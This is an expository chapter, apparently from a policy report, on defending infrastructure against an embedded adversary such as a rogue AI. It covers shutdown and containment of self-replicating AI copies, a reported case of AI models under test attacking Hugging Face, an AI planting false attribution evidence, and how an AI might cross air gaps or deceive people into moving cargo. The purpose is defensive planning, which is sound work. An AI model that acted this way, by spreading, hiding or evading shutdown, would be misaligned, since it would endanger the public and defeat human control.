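
### One faulty update

Even two cloud providers may depend on the same products from other companies. Many large organisations use CrowdStrike's security software, whichever cloud they use. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a routine update for Windows machines, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was meant to collect information on new methods of attack, but it made the machines crash and restart repeatedly.

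Tech Monitor reported that CrowdStrike corrected the faulty update by 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, yet it caused serious disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations. The harm was so large because careful organisations buy this kind of product for their most important computers.

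Distance made no difference to which machines failed. The unaffected machines ran Mac or Linux systems, had not received the update, or came online after the correction. If an airline had one computer centre in London and another in Singapore, the distance did not protect it when both ran the same security software on Windows. Running one centre on Linux, or installing its updates a day later, would have helped.

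The 2024 CrowdStrike failure was an accident. The company knew within minutes that something was wrong, wanted to fix it, and knew which file to withdraw. An adversary in the same position would choose a worse moment, would not issue a correction, and might first disable the tools that staff needed for repairs. The failure is therefore good evidence of how far the effects of one shared component can reach, but a country would probably take longer to recover from a deliberate attack.

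### Thirty power sites in Poland

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked scattered sites in Poland, trying to wreck equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

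The farms were in different places but had much in common. Substations of this kind are typically unmanned and managed remotely. CERT Polska found the same makes of equipment at many of them, often with passwords set by the manufacturer or installer. It also noted that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. The attackers at least partly automated the damage to devices, and the farms lost contact with the grid operators.

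At some sites the operator's computer survived undamaged because it had a different administrator password, which the attackers tried and failed to break. The different password lowered β in the formula at almost no cost, while another hundred kilometres of distance would not have lowered it.

The farms kept generating electricity even though the attackers had wrecked their equipment for remote control and communication, because the turbines and solar panels could run without it. CERT Polska warned that the attackers' access had put generation at risk too. But losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time, because together they supplied too small a share of its power. Dispersal therefore protected the grid, though not the individual farms. An attack on many more farms with the same equipment could have had a different result.

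β can't be calculated reliably from this case because the figure of 30 includes only the farms that the attackers damaged, not any they tried and failed to enter. At the large heat plant, which the attackers may have entered as early as March, ordinary security software recognised their destructive program and blocked it. A senior minister said that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about the grid unless the minister meant that plant's customers.

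CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed in August 2026 that the attackers had also hit a smaller heat plant, which they entered from a wind farm. The two sites had no direct relationship, but the regional grid operator communicated with both over the same private mobile data network. The industry regarded such networks as closed to outsiders. This one let any connected device contact any other, which is common in Poland and probably abroad.

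The attackers needed no time to travel from the wind farm to the heat plant, but they needed time to understand the plant. They spent 11 days exploring before they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Even then they failed to reach some of the motor controls, most likely because they hadn't finished exploring. Unfamiliar equipment slowed them roughly as bad roads slow an army. A capable AI system might do the same work much faster, so a defender can't count on having 11 days.

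On-site staff made the biggest difference. They began restoring the plant's controllers at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the disruption began and while the attackers were still in the network. They did not know they were under attack and thought a contractor had made a mistake. The outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depended on the plant kept their heating. At an unmanned wind farm, someone would first have had to drive to the site.

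### A physical attack from inside the country

Physical attackers can get round distance too, but they have to do more work. In June 2025, Ukraine brought small drones into Russia in cargo containers, launched them from trucks and struck Russia's strategic bombers. Drones this small could not have flown to the airfields from Ukraine. The Hudson Institute commentary concludes that Ukraine neutralised Russia's strategic distance with "a few cargo containers and drones".

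Before their drones could strike Russian airfields, Ukrainians had to obtain and adapt them, hide them in containers, get them into Russia, and bring the trucks carrying them close enough to several airfields. They had to do this without anyone informing the Russian authorities. A suspicious border guard, a curious driver or a breakdown on the road could have exposed the plan. The drones crossed the last few kilometres in minutes, but the whole journey was slow and dangerous. Distance still slowed the attacker, but the defender did not benefit from the delay because it did not notice the preparations.

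Hudson sensibly concludes that depth against such raids depends on intelligence and counterintelligence services that can discover them early. The same would apply to an AI adversary that wanted to bring weapons or robots to a place where it had none. Software cannot pack a container or drive an ordinary truck, so it would have to pay people to do so or deceive them into it.

An embedded adversary would have some advantages over the Ukrainian planners. If it controlled a freight company's computers, it could book the trucks, write the customs papers and keep the shipment off any list for inspection. The drivers might have no idea what they were carrying. Fewer people would then have to know about the plan, which removes one of the usual ways such plans are discovered. But the cargo would still be physically in the truck, and an inspector who opened the doors would see it even if the papers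 were false.

Distance and dispersal therefore protect against some threats far better than others:

| Threat | Does distance help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Invading army | Yes | It has to cross the ground and supply itself on the way. |
| Fire, flood or earthquake | Yes | The same one seldom reaches sites 100 km apart. |
| Missiles and long-range drones | Partly | Copies outside the war zone survive, but neighbouring sites may fall together. |
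| Weapons smuggled into the country | Partly | Moving them is slow and risks discovery, but the final strike comes from close by. |
| Robots and drones that the adversary takes over | Partly | They have to travel, but only from where they already are. |
| Intruder in one site's network | Partly | Other sites keep working unless they share a network or passwords with it. |
| Intruder in shared software or a supplier's updates | No | It can reach every site that uses them, however far apart the sites are. |

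## Cutting connections once an attack has begun

A defender who gets no warning can still try to create distance after the attack has begun by cutting connections, so that a remote intruder has to get someone to the site. Isolation means running a normally connected system with its outside connections cut. Containment, a broader term, means stopping an AI system from spreading or acting by denying it networks, computing or power.

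Defenders can disconnect at four scales. The staff of a single facility can unplug it. A cloud provider can cut off one of its regions. A government can close the country's links abroad or shut down networks inside it. A group of governments, or a single very determined government, could try to shut down the internet everywhere.

Small cuts are fast and do little harm to the defender. The water operator in CISA's exercise isolated machines within 20 minutes, and AISI isolated its affected systems in about an hour. Cutting off a cloud region would take service away from all its customers, much as the Iranian strikes did in Bahrain, although the data would survive. Larger cuts catch more of the adversary's copies, but they do more harm and more people have to agree to them.

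Cutting a connection protects a system only if the adversary is on the other side. Unlike an invading army, which stays on its own side of the front, an AI embedded in the defender's infrastructure may be on both sides of any connection the defender cuts. If a country closes its links abroad, for example, any copies of the AI already running on its own computers remain inside.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the common reply that somebody can switch off a dangerous AI assumes that people notice the danger in time, that the AI is confined to machines they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. All three assumptions can hold for one model in one known data centre, but they could all fail if an adversary has spread through a country's power, water and telephone networks.

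### From detection to disconnection

The defender has to detect the attack, attribute it, authorise a response and carry it out. Detection took from two minutes to more than five years in the cases described earlier.

Attribution means working out who or what is behind an attack, and it can take longer than the attack itself. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI's staff began to see signs of their models' involvement on the weekend of 18 July, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Attribution was easy in one respect, because OpenAI could check its own records and was willing to admit its models' involvement.

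Somebody also needs the power to order the cut. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes attempts to create this power by law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures: stopping a model from running, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting down a whole system.

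These powers suit a model that its developer still controls. A developer cannot recall a hostile copy running on stolen machines, so the order has to go to whoever owns the machines or the network. Those owners may include thousands of companies in dozens of countries.

*The Law of Stop* notes that cutting a computer's power may corrupt its logs and does not undo what the AI has already done elsewhere. A defender who cuts the power before tracing the attack may never learn who was responsible. Unplugging the network cable usually preserves more evidence.

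An invented example shows how much these steps could cost. Suppose that an AI system starts with 100 copies and doubles them every day, while the defender takes ten days to respond. If d is the doubling time, the number of copies after t days is:

copies = starting copies × 2^(t/d)

| Step | Days taken | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | 800 |
| Attribute | 4 | 12,800 |
| Authorise | 2 | 51,200 |
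| Carry out | 1 | 102,400 |

The number of copies has grown about 1,000-fold. Half of them appear on the last day, while technicians carry out an order leaders have already given. Saving a day at any step halves the final number.

This rate of growth cannot last long. Palisade's test copies took less than an hour to install the next one on an easy target, but a system that doubled every hour for ten days would need more computers than there are atoms in the Earth. Suitable computers would run out much sooner. Running 102,400 copies of a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B would take about 102,400 data-centre processors, and more capable models usually need several processors per copy. Because these processors are expensive, their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them.

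*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that cloud providers, online financial services and job platforms verify their customers' identities to make it harder for an AI system to rent computers or hire people. It also proposes searching widely for software weaknesses in advance and asking the public not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

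Deleting copies early greatly slows their spread. If defenders delete a quarter of the copies each day, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.5 a day instead of 2, and after ten days it has grown 58-fold instead of 1,000-fold. That is slightly better than shortening the whole response from ten days to six, which would leave 64-fold growth. If they delete half the copies each day, growth stops. Ordinary system administrators can do much of this work without waiting for a head of government's decision.

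The example fits an adversary that is still spreading. One that has been in place for months may already have access to every system it needs, and copying itself further would only make it easier to find. In that case, the ten days matter mainly because of the damage it can do in that time.

Where the copies run also affects whether the last step is possible. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but they say it is unclear whether shutting down one that has spread widely to personal computers is technically feasible.

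### An exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise to test this kind of decision with people who might have to make it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

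In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

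The players' plans for the first turn depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

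Difficulty identifying the attacker can do more than delay the response. An AI adversary could plant false evidence against China and turn the two countries best able to contain it against each other. The players in the scenario learned the attacker's identity after a week, but real defenders might not if the adversary hid its tracks.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret options. These were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government that agreed on such steps beforehand could take them before it finished attributing the attack, which would save four of the ten days in the example above.

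In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down only the machines that the attacker might have infected, but they judged the government's ability to do this to be poor. They did not know which connected machines were in use in the country or which were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors instead. The government would also have needed cooperation from the companies that make and run the machines, including some abroad. Some players added that a shutdown switch would have to be built into the hardware, because an intruder could disable a software switch.

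Even giving the order might be hard. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have got into much of the world's telephone and data networks, so officials could not rely on their usual means of communication. Two groups discussed whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines but could not agree, because people might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

In RAND's scenario, the AI had already spread almost everywhere, which partly explains why the players were pessimistic about defeating it. Their judgement about selective shutdown is better evidence, because the scenario assumed that the government's abilities had hardly changed, and the officials among the players knew those abilities from their own work.

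### How large a cut to make

A government that can cut connections still has to decide how much to disconnect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. It also distinguishes a hostile AI system, which works against the people trying to stop it, from an accident in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene.

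| Class | Disruption | Measures against a hostile AI | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, limits on speed, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down networks, computing clusters or cloud regions; disabling robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
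| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries |

The step from class 0 to class 1 is large. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would seldom involve just two or three, because copies would probably have spread already. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve them for cases where the loss of human control is imminent, the evidence is very strong, and approval has come from the highest political level.

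He ties the choice to a rule: the harm needed to justify a class of measures should be roughly as large as the harm those measures would cause. Put simply, a measure should not cost more than the harm it stops. This is sensible, but a government that waited for the actual damage to reach that level would act too late to prevent it. It needs to compare the cost of disconnecting with the harm still to come:

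disconnect if e × p × H > C

Here H is the further harm the attack would do if it continued, p is the probability that the threat is real, e is the share of that harm that disconnecting would prevent, and C is the cost of disconnecting. Suppose a national shutdown would cost $2 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance that an attack will do $50 billion of further harm. If the shutdown would prevent half of that harm, its expected benefit is $5 billion and it is worth ordering. If it would prevent only a tenth, because most of the adversary's copies are already inside the country, the expected benefit is $1 billion, which is less than the shutdown would cost.

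Investigating for longer makes p more certain, but H shrinks meanwhile because some of the harm has already happened. The cost C also grows every day. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in force until someone had verified that the threat was gone, because dormant copies could restart on reconnection. The cost of a shutdown may therefore depend more on how soon defenders are willing to end it than on the decision to begin it.

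If waterworks and hospitals are prepared to run disconnected for a while, cutting connections does less harm, and leaders are more likely to order it in time. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile AI might then be less willing to attack, because it would have to take the threat of a shutdown seriously.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act without waiting for authorisation. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. If the breaker itself fails, the system should end up disconnected. The speed of a circuit breaker could also help against an adversary, but the adversary could trigger it on purpose. If a false alarm disconnects a power station, an attacker who wants the power off only needs to raise one. Automatic disconnection therefore suits a single laboratory or data centre, where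 a false alarm does little harm, much better than a national grid.

### Iran and Russia disconnect for defence

Two governments have recently shut down large parts of their own internet, citing defence. Both were facing human enemies, but the shutdowns show how quickly a country can disconnect and what it gives up.

Iran began restricting internet access on 13 June 2025, as its war with Israel started. Miaan Group's *Iran's Stealth Blackout Report* (2025) distinguishes several days of government-directed disruption from a near-total blackout of international traffic between 18 and 21 June. Worldcrunch describes 91 million people spending 72 hours without email, WhatsApp or any other way to communicate outside the country. Service began to return on 21 June and appeared normal on 25 June. Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran* puts the total duration at 11 days and 22 hours.

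The government cut about 90 percent of international traffic according to Filterwatch (2025), or about 97 percent according to BTW Media's *Tehran cuts global internet by 97% to counter cyber threats*. Iran could do this without stopping everything at home because it had spent years building a domestic network, the National Information Network. The government moved online activity onto it, and Filterwatch found that domestic services did not fully halt. Even with this preparation, the near-total cut came five days after the first restrictions. In the example above, copies that doubled daily would have multiplied 32-fold in that time.

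The Iranian government said the blackout was meant to disrupt covert Israeli operations and prevent cyberattacks. BTW Media notes that it followed attacks on local banks and on Nobitex, a cryptocurrency platform. There is no good public evidence that the blackout stopped any further attack. It would have hindered hackers working from abroad, but it could not have removed a program already running in an Iranian bank, and the domestic network would have kept carrying that program's messages.

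Iran had also cut its internet during protests in 2019 and 2022, so defence may not have been the only motive. Deccan Herald's *Shutting down the web won't shut out spies* cites a cybersecurity expert at Miaan who says restrictions have worsened with each shutdown. People who have seen this have reason to doubt the next emergency, even if it is real.

Russia has used shorter, more local cuts, but far more of them. Since mid-2025 it has repeatedly switched off mobile internet to stop Ukrainian drones from using mobile networks to navigate. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) cites a count of about 2,000 shutdowns a month, based largely on users' reports. According to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies*, blackouts in 2025 affected an estimated 146 million people and lasted 37,166 hours in total. A year has only 8,760 hours, so many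 of them must have overlapped. The article puts the cost of such cuts across Europe at $11 billion for the year and attributes most of the cuts to Russia.

When mobile internet is shut off, card payments and taxi apps stop working, and deliveries and banking become unreliable. Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the shutdowns in Russia were driving some state companies back to landlines.

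Russian Election Monitor cites an investigation that found that only about 40 percent of initial shutdowns coincided with drone attacks, and some took place as far away as Siberia and the Russian Far East. The authorities may have been acting early in case an attack came. That is reasonable for any one shutdown, but doing it repeatedly causes the full disruption many times when there is no attack to stop.

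The effect on the drones also seems limited. In *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026), Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian lawyer and digital rights expert, says that the shutdowns certainly reduce attacks to some extent, but that drones can also use satellite navigation and radio, and that the number of drone attacks has gone up. The shutdowns may still have helped, because Ukraine might have launched even more attacks if mobile networks had stayed on. But the continued attacks show that cutting one means of communication will not stop an attacker who has others, and an AI adversary in many networks would have plenty.

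The shutdowns have harmed Russia's own defences in ways the authorities seem not to have foreseen. Many Russians get attack warnings through Telegram or phone apps, which stop working when the internet does. In 2025, drones hit a plant in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 35. No siren had sounded, and the mobile internet was disrupted. The monitoring group Na Svyazi argued that a timely warning could have saved the victims. The government's list of approved services that should work during a shutdown includes its emergency app, but Darbinyan said that even this app's alerts may fail, because they pass through Google's systems, which are not on the list.

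A defender who expects to cut connections in a crisis would benefit from a drill to find such hidden dependencies. Russia's repeated shutdowns expose them as a drill would, but at great expense, and after more than a year the shutdowns still interrupt warnings. As of 21 September 2026, 59 regions had reported restrictions.

Russians have put up with the shutdowns for longer than one might expect. In a March 2026 poll, 77 percent reported problems with mobile internet in the past month. President Putin's approval rating was 86 percent in May 2025, as the shutdowns began to spread, and 85 percent that December. The share of people who thought the country was going in the right direction fell from 73 percent in May 2025 to 55 percent in April 2026, but rising prices, taxes and the war explain at least part of that. A democracy might find such cuts harder to sustain.

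### Trying to disconnect the whole world

If copies of the AI had spread through many countries, no national shutdown would reach them all. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) covers only measures with worldwide effect that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It considers their use only against an AI system that threatens the survival of the US government or humanity.

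One option is to shut down the internet. Networks route traffic by telling one another which addresses they can reach, and a few very large carriers connect the other networks. If nearly all of these carriers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and their engineers and automatic systems would likely notice and reverse the change.

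Another approach is to disable the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes it the more practical target. Stored copies of the directory would keep names working at first, but most lookups would fail after about a day. However, the names exist for people's convenience, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, so the measure might hurt the defenders more than the adversary.

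Physically disconnecting the internet would avoid that problem. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. The rest would still get through by satellite, private cables and connections within countries. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government.

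A partial shutdown could still help, because an AI system is weaker when its many copies must coordinate over slow, unreliable links. But any internet shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to find and remove the copies worldwide, without the internet to help them coordinate.

The other drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space above the areas where the AI runs. Each explosion produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronic equipment on the ground, but the pulse is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, and covering all of the land would take about 1,500.

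He first questions whether this would work. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, so data centres might protect their computers rather well. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without setting off a warhead. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, which would give an adversary time to react.

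The pulses might well harm people more than they harmed the AI. They could wreck the electricity grid, which hospitals and water systems need, while an adversary with shielded robots or stored backups recovered. Other nuclear powers would be unable to tell the pulses from a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If the defender knows which data centres the AI is using, cutting their power is a far better choice. The pulses would have an advantage only if the defender did not know, and it would then have to use them over such a large area that they could do more harm than the attack.

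Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other AI programs. Some would spread through computers and use up the processing power it needed, and others would hunt down its copies and delete them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter program under tight human control might be too weak to win, but one without such limits could become a second rogue AI. Gruetzemacher would use such programs after containment to remove what was left of the AI, since they do not immediately cut off what it runs on.

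None of these options gives a defender a reliable way to create distance at the last moment. Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential, and that governments should agree on plans before one begins. Many countries could then make smaller cuts at the same time, where they would help most, so that no single country would have to try to cut connections worldwide.

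## Air-gapped plants and regions

Disconnecting a plant or region in a crisis does far less harm if it can run on its own. An air gap could protect such a plant as distance protected the factories in the Urals, even if the plant is in the middle of the capital.

### What crosses an air gap

An intruder outside an air gap has no live connection, so it can't watch the operators' screens or correct its mistakes. This is a serious handicap in operational technology (OT), where every plant is different.

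But a plant still needs things from outside. Somebody has to carry in software updates on a memory stick or a laptop. Contractors plug their own test equipment into the machines they service. Replacement controllers arrive with software that the plant's staff did not write and usually can't inspect. The staff come and go every day, and an attacker could deceive, bribe or threaten any of them.

Stuxnet crossed an air gap to wreck centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The program could spread on memory sticks, and it infected several Iranian companies that did industrial work, so an engineer could have carried it in unknowingly. Once inside, it searched for the specific equipment setup that drove the centrifuges and left other machines alone. While it changed the centrifuges' speed, it played recordings of normal readings to the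 operators.

Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Iran's enrichment plant and is usually cited as proof that air gaps fail, but the gap made the attack much harder. The attackers, whom most experts believe to have been the United States and Israel, had to learn the plant's layout in advance and write nearly every decision into the program, because they could not count on reaching it afterwards. This work took skilled teams years. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

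A capable AI system could write such a program much faster, but it would still need to know what was on the other side of the gap. It would also have trouble sending a copy of itself, since few control rooms have a processor that could run it. It would normally send an ordinary program with fixed instructions, which could not adapt if something unexpected happened.

Many supposed air gaps don't exist. Attackers moved from a Polish wind farm to a heat plant through a private mobile network that the industry had regarded as closed. Research by the security company Forescout found that OT often shares parts of a network with ordinary office equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). In a survey of critical infrastructure leaders, 68 percent could not see every device connected to their networks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical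 infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*).

Some plants need a connection to send readings out, for instance to a grid operator. A data diode lets them do this without opening a way in. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and a detector at the other. The plant's end has no detector, so no data can come back along the fibre, whatever software an intruder controls.

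Many programs stop working across a diode because they wait for a reply before they send more data, and no reply can arrive. A diode can also point inwards, to bring updates into a secret network without letting secrets out, but it then does nothing to stop a harmful file from entering.

### A plan for three months alone

Most infrastructure will stay connected in normal times because remote monitoring and repair save money, so the realistic aim is a plant that can disconnect when it has to. In *CI Fortify*, published in October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, said operators should be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely and fast.

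In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate followed up with the detailed technical part of its *CI Fortify*, written with allied agencies. It has six steps, which a fictional waterworks can illustrate.

The waterworks first lists the minimum systems it needs to deliver water, including pumps and chlorine dosing but not billing. It then identifies its most important customers, such as a hospital and a military base, and sets a target in litres a day based on their needs. This target may be well below normal output, which makes isolation easier.

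Next, the waterworks groups its equipment by how critical and how exposed each machine is, so that machines in one group can share protection. It then records every connection to the vital systems, including links to the office network, the pump maker's remote access, cloud services and the power company. For each link, it notes who owns it, what it carries and how long the waterworks can do without it.

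The fifth step, probably the most expensive, is to build places where staff can cut the connections. The agencies distinguish isolation from separation, which means that vital systems share no active equipment with other networks, not even a switch. Isolation depends on separation, because if a waterworks runs its pumps and office computers through the same switch, staff can't isolate the pumps by unplugging the office.

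The main danger in disconnecting a plant is its hidden dependence on outside services. The control room may check passwords against a server in head office, store its backups there, or take the time from the internet. The digital certificates that computers use to identify themselves to one another also expire on a set date. A waterworks might disconnect without any trouble and then find in the seventh week that two of its machines reject each other's messages because a certificate has expired. The agencies want operators to move such services inside the plant.

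A waterworks with pumping stations in twenty villages has a harder problem, because the stations need to communicate. The best solution is a cable that only the vital systems use. If the waterworks must rent a line from a telephone company, the agencies recommend treating the line as hostile and encrypting all traffic with a dedicated device at each end.

Finally, the waterworks writes a plan and tests it. The agencies give the example of an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five stages:

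1. It stops staff from reaching the OT from home.
2. It stops staff on site from reaching the OT remotely.
3. It cuts all links between the OT and other networks.
4. It cuts less important links to other companies' OT.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan. It also has to test all its vital systems together, because testing only some may miss a dependency.

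Heidi Hutchison, an official at the directorate, explained the choice of three months in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. A company can manage without its billing system for a week or two without making real changes, but three months forces it to work out how it would keep operating. She called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience", to be used after gentler restrictions. The directorate is not a regulator and can't make anyone comply.

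The three-month figure is thus meant to prompt planning and is not based on an estimate of how long an attack would last. It is still a useful benchmark, since it is almost twice the 50 days that the imaginary army in the first section took to cover 1,000 km.

### How many operators could do it

No published survey counts the operators that could last three months. The closest evidence is a 2026 survey of 696 industrial practitioners by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 percent said their processes could partly do so, and 40 percent did not know.

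Their leaders were far more confident. Every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if an attacker took over the whole office network. Of these, 38 percent thought it could run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 percent thought it could run for a while on manual controls. The sample of leaders was smaller, and only 14 percent of them reported routine technical testing. Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, said that an assumed capability doesn't count as one until it has been tested.

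The two groups answered different questions, which explains part of the gap. An isolated plant can keep using its own control computers, which is much easier than sending people to turn valves. The 15 percent therefore probably understates how many plants could run in isolation for more than two days. But if an intruder is already in those computers, staff may have to switch them off too, and then the lower figure is the right one.

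Governments already plan for that case. CISA, which runs its own version of the programme, tells operators to assume that telephone networks, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may have some access to OT networks, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months. The assumption about OT access makes an embedded adversary the normal case, so a plan that works only with clean control computers isn't enough.

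People and suppliers also limit isolation. In the SANS survey, 68 percent of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or put operations at severe risk. If their main automation supplier disappeared, 58 percent said they would be down within a year, and 10 percent said they could carry on indefinitely. The supplier finding is fairly encouraging for a three-month target, although losing a supplier is a milder problem than an attack.

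WaterISAC, the American water industry's security body, notes in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* that many utilities cannot physically isolate every site. CISA (2026) offered temporary measures for operators in this position but still considered physical isolation the most effective way to reduce their risk.

On this evidence, a few operators could probably last three months today, but most could not show that they can, and many don't know whether they can. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid give some reason for optimism. iTnews reports that Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand during the attacks, without a rehearsed plan. But they were used to manual equipment, and each attack hit only part of the grid.

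### From a plant to a region

A waterworks that can run alone is of little use if the power fails. An air-gapped region is an area whose essential services can all run for a long period without outside data connections. It needs at least the following:

| Service | What has to work locally |
|---|---|
| Power | Enough generation for essential users, a control room, and a way to restart after a blackout |
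| Water | Pumps, treatment chemicals, and staff who can run the plant by hand |
| Communications | Telephone exchanges or radios that don't depend on a distant control centre |
| Payments | Cash, or cards that work without contacting a bank |
| Food distribution | Warehouses, fuel, and delivery lists that staff can use without head office |
| Government | Local copies of essential records, and officials with authority to act alone |

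The region needs all six of these at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of lasting three months, the chance that all six would last would be 53 percent. For a 90 percent chance of keeping all six, each would need a chance above 98 percent. In practice a region can survive without some of them for a while, but losing power or communications is more serious because the rest depend on them.

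On 8 July 2026 an accidental nationwide fault at Telstra, an Australian telephone company, interrupted emergency calls for millions of users, iTnews reports. It also disrupted regional trains in the state of Victoria and card payments in shops. A region with its own power and water could still lose all three services if its telephone network depended on equipment in another city.

Sweden is better prepared than most countries for payment disruptions. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* describes an agreement between the central bank and the payments industry, in force since 1 July 2026, that lets most adults buy food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and PIN during a disruption of up to seven days. That would cover a broken cable or a short national shutdown. In a three-month disruption, a region would need cash, local credit or rationing, because shops accepting cards offline wouldn't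 know whether customers had any money left.

A region that has cut its data links still depends on its neighbours for stable electricity if they share a power grid. Generators on a shared grid have to turn in step, and a sudden failure in one area can trip power stations hundreds of kilometres away. An adversary that controlled generators outside the region could therefore harm it through the power lines, without a data link. A region that can separate its grid from its neighbours' is safer from this, but once separated it has to balance supply and demand with fewer power stations and no outside help when one fails.

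### Restarting the grid

If the separation comes too late, the region has to restart from nothing, which is called a black start. Most large power stations can't start alone, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity before the station can produce any. Engineers begin with a source that can start itself, such as a diesel generator or a small hydroelectric plant. They use it to energise a line to a larger station, which then supplies power to start the next. They add customers a few at a time, because too much demand would stop the generators again.

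Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight separate areas running from black starts within about three hours, though some first attempts failed and some lines kept tripping. Engineers had fully restored Portugal's transmission network after 12 hours and Spain's after 15 and a half.

This was fast, but conditions were good. Nobody was attacking, the control systems gave accurate readings, and ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* notes that links to France and Morocco helped. An isolated region would have none of these advantages. According to Digital Substation, the final report on the blackout called for compulsory black-start tests every three years.

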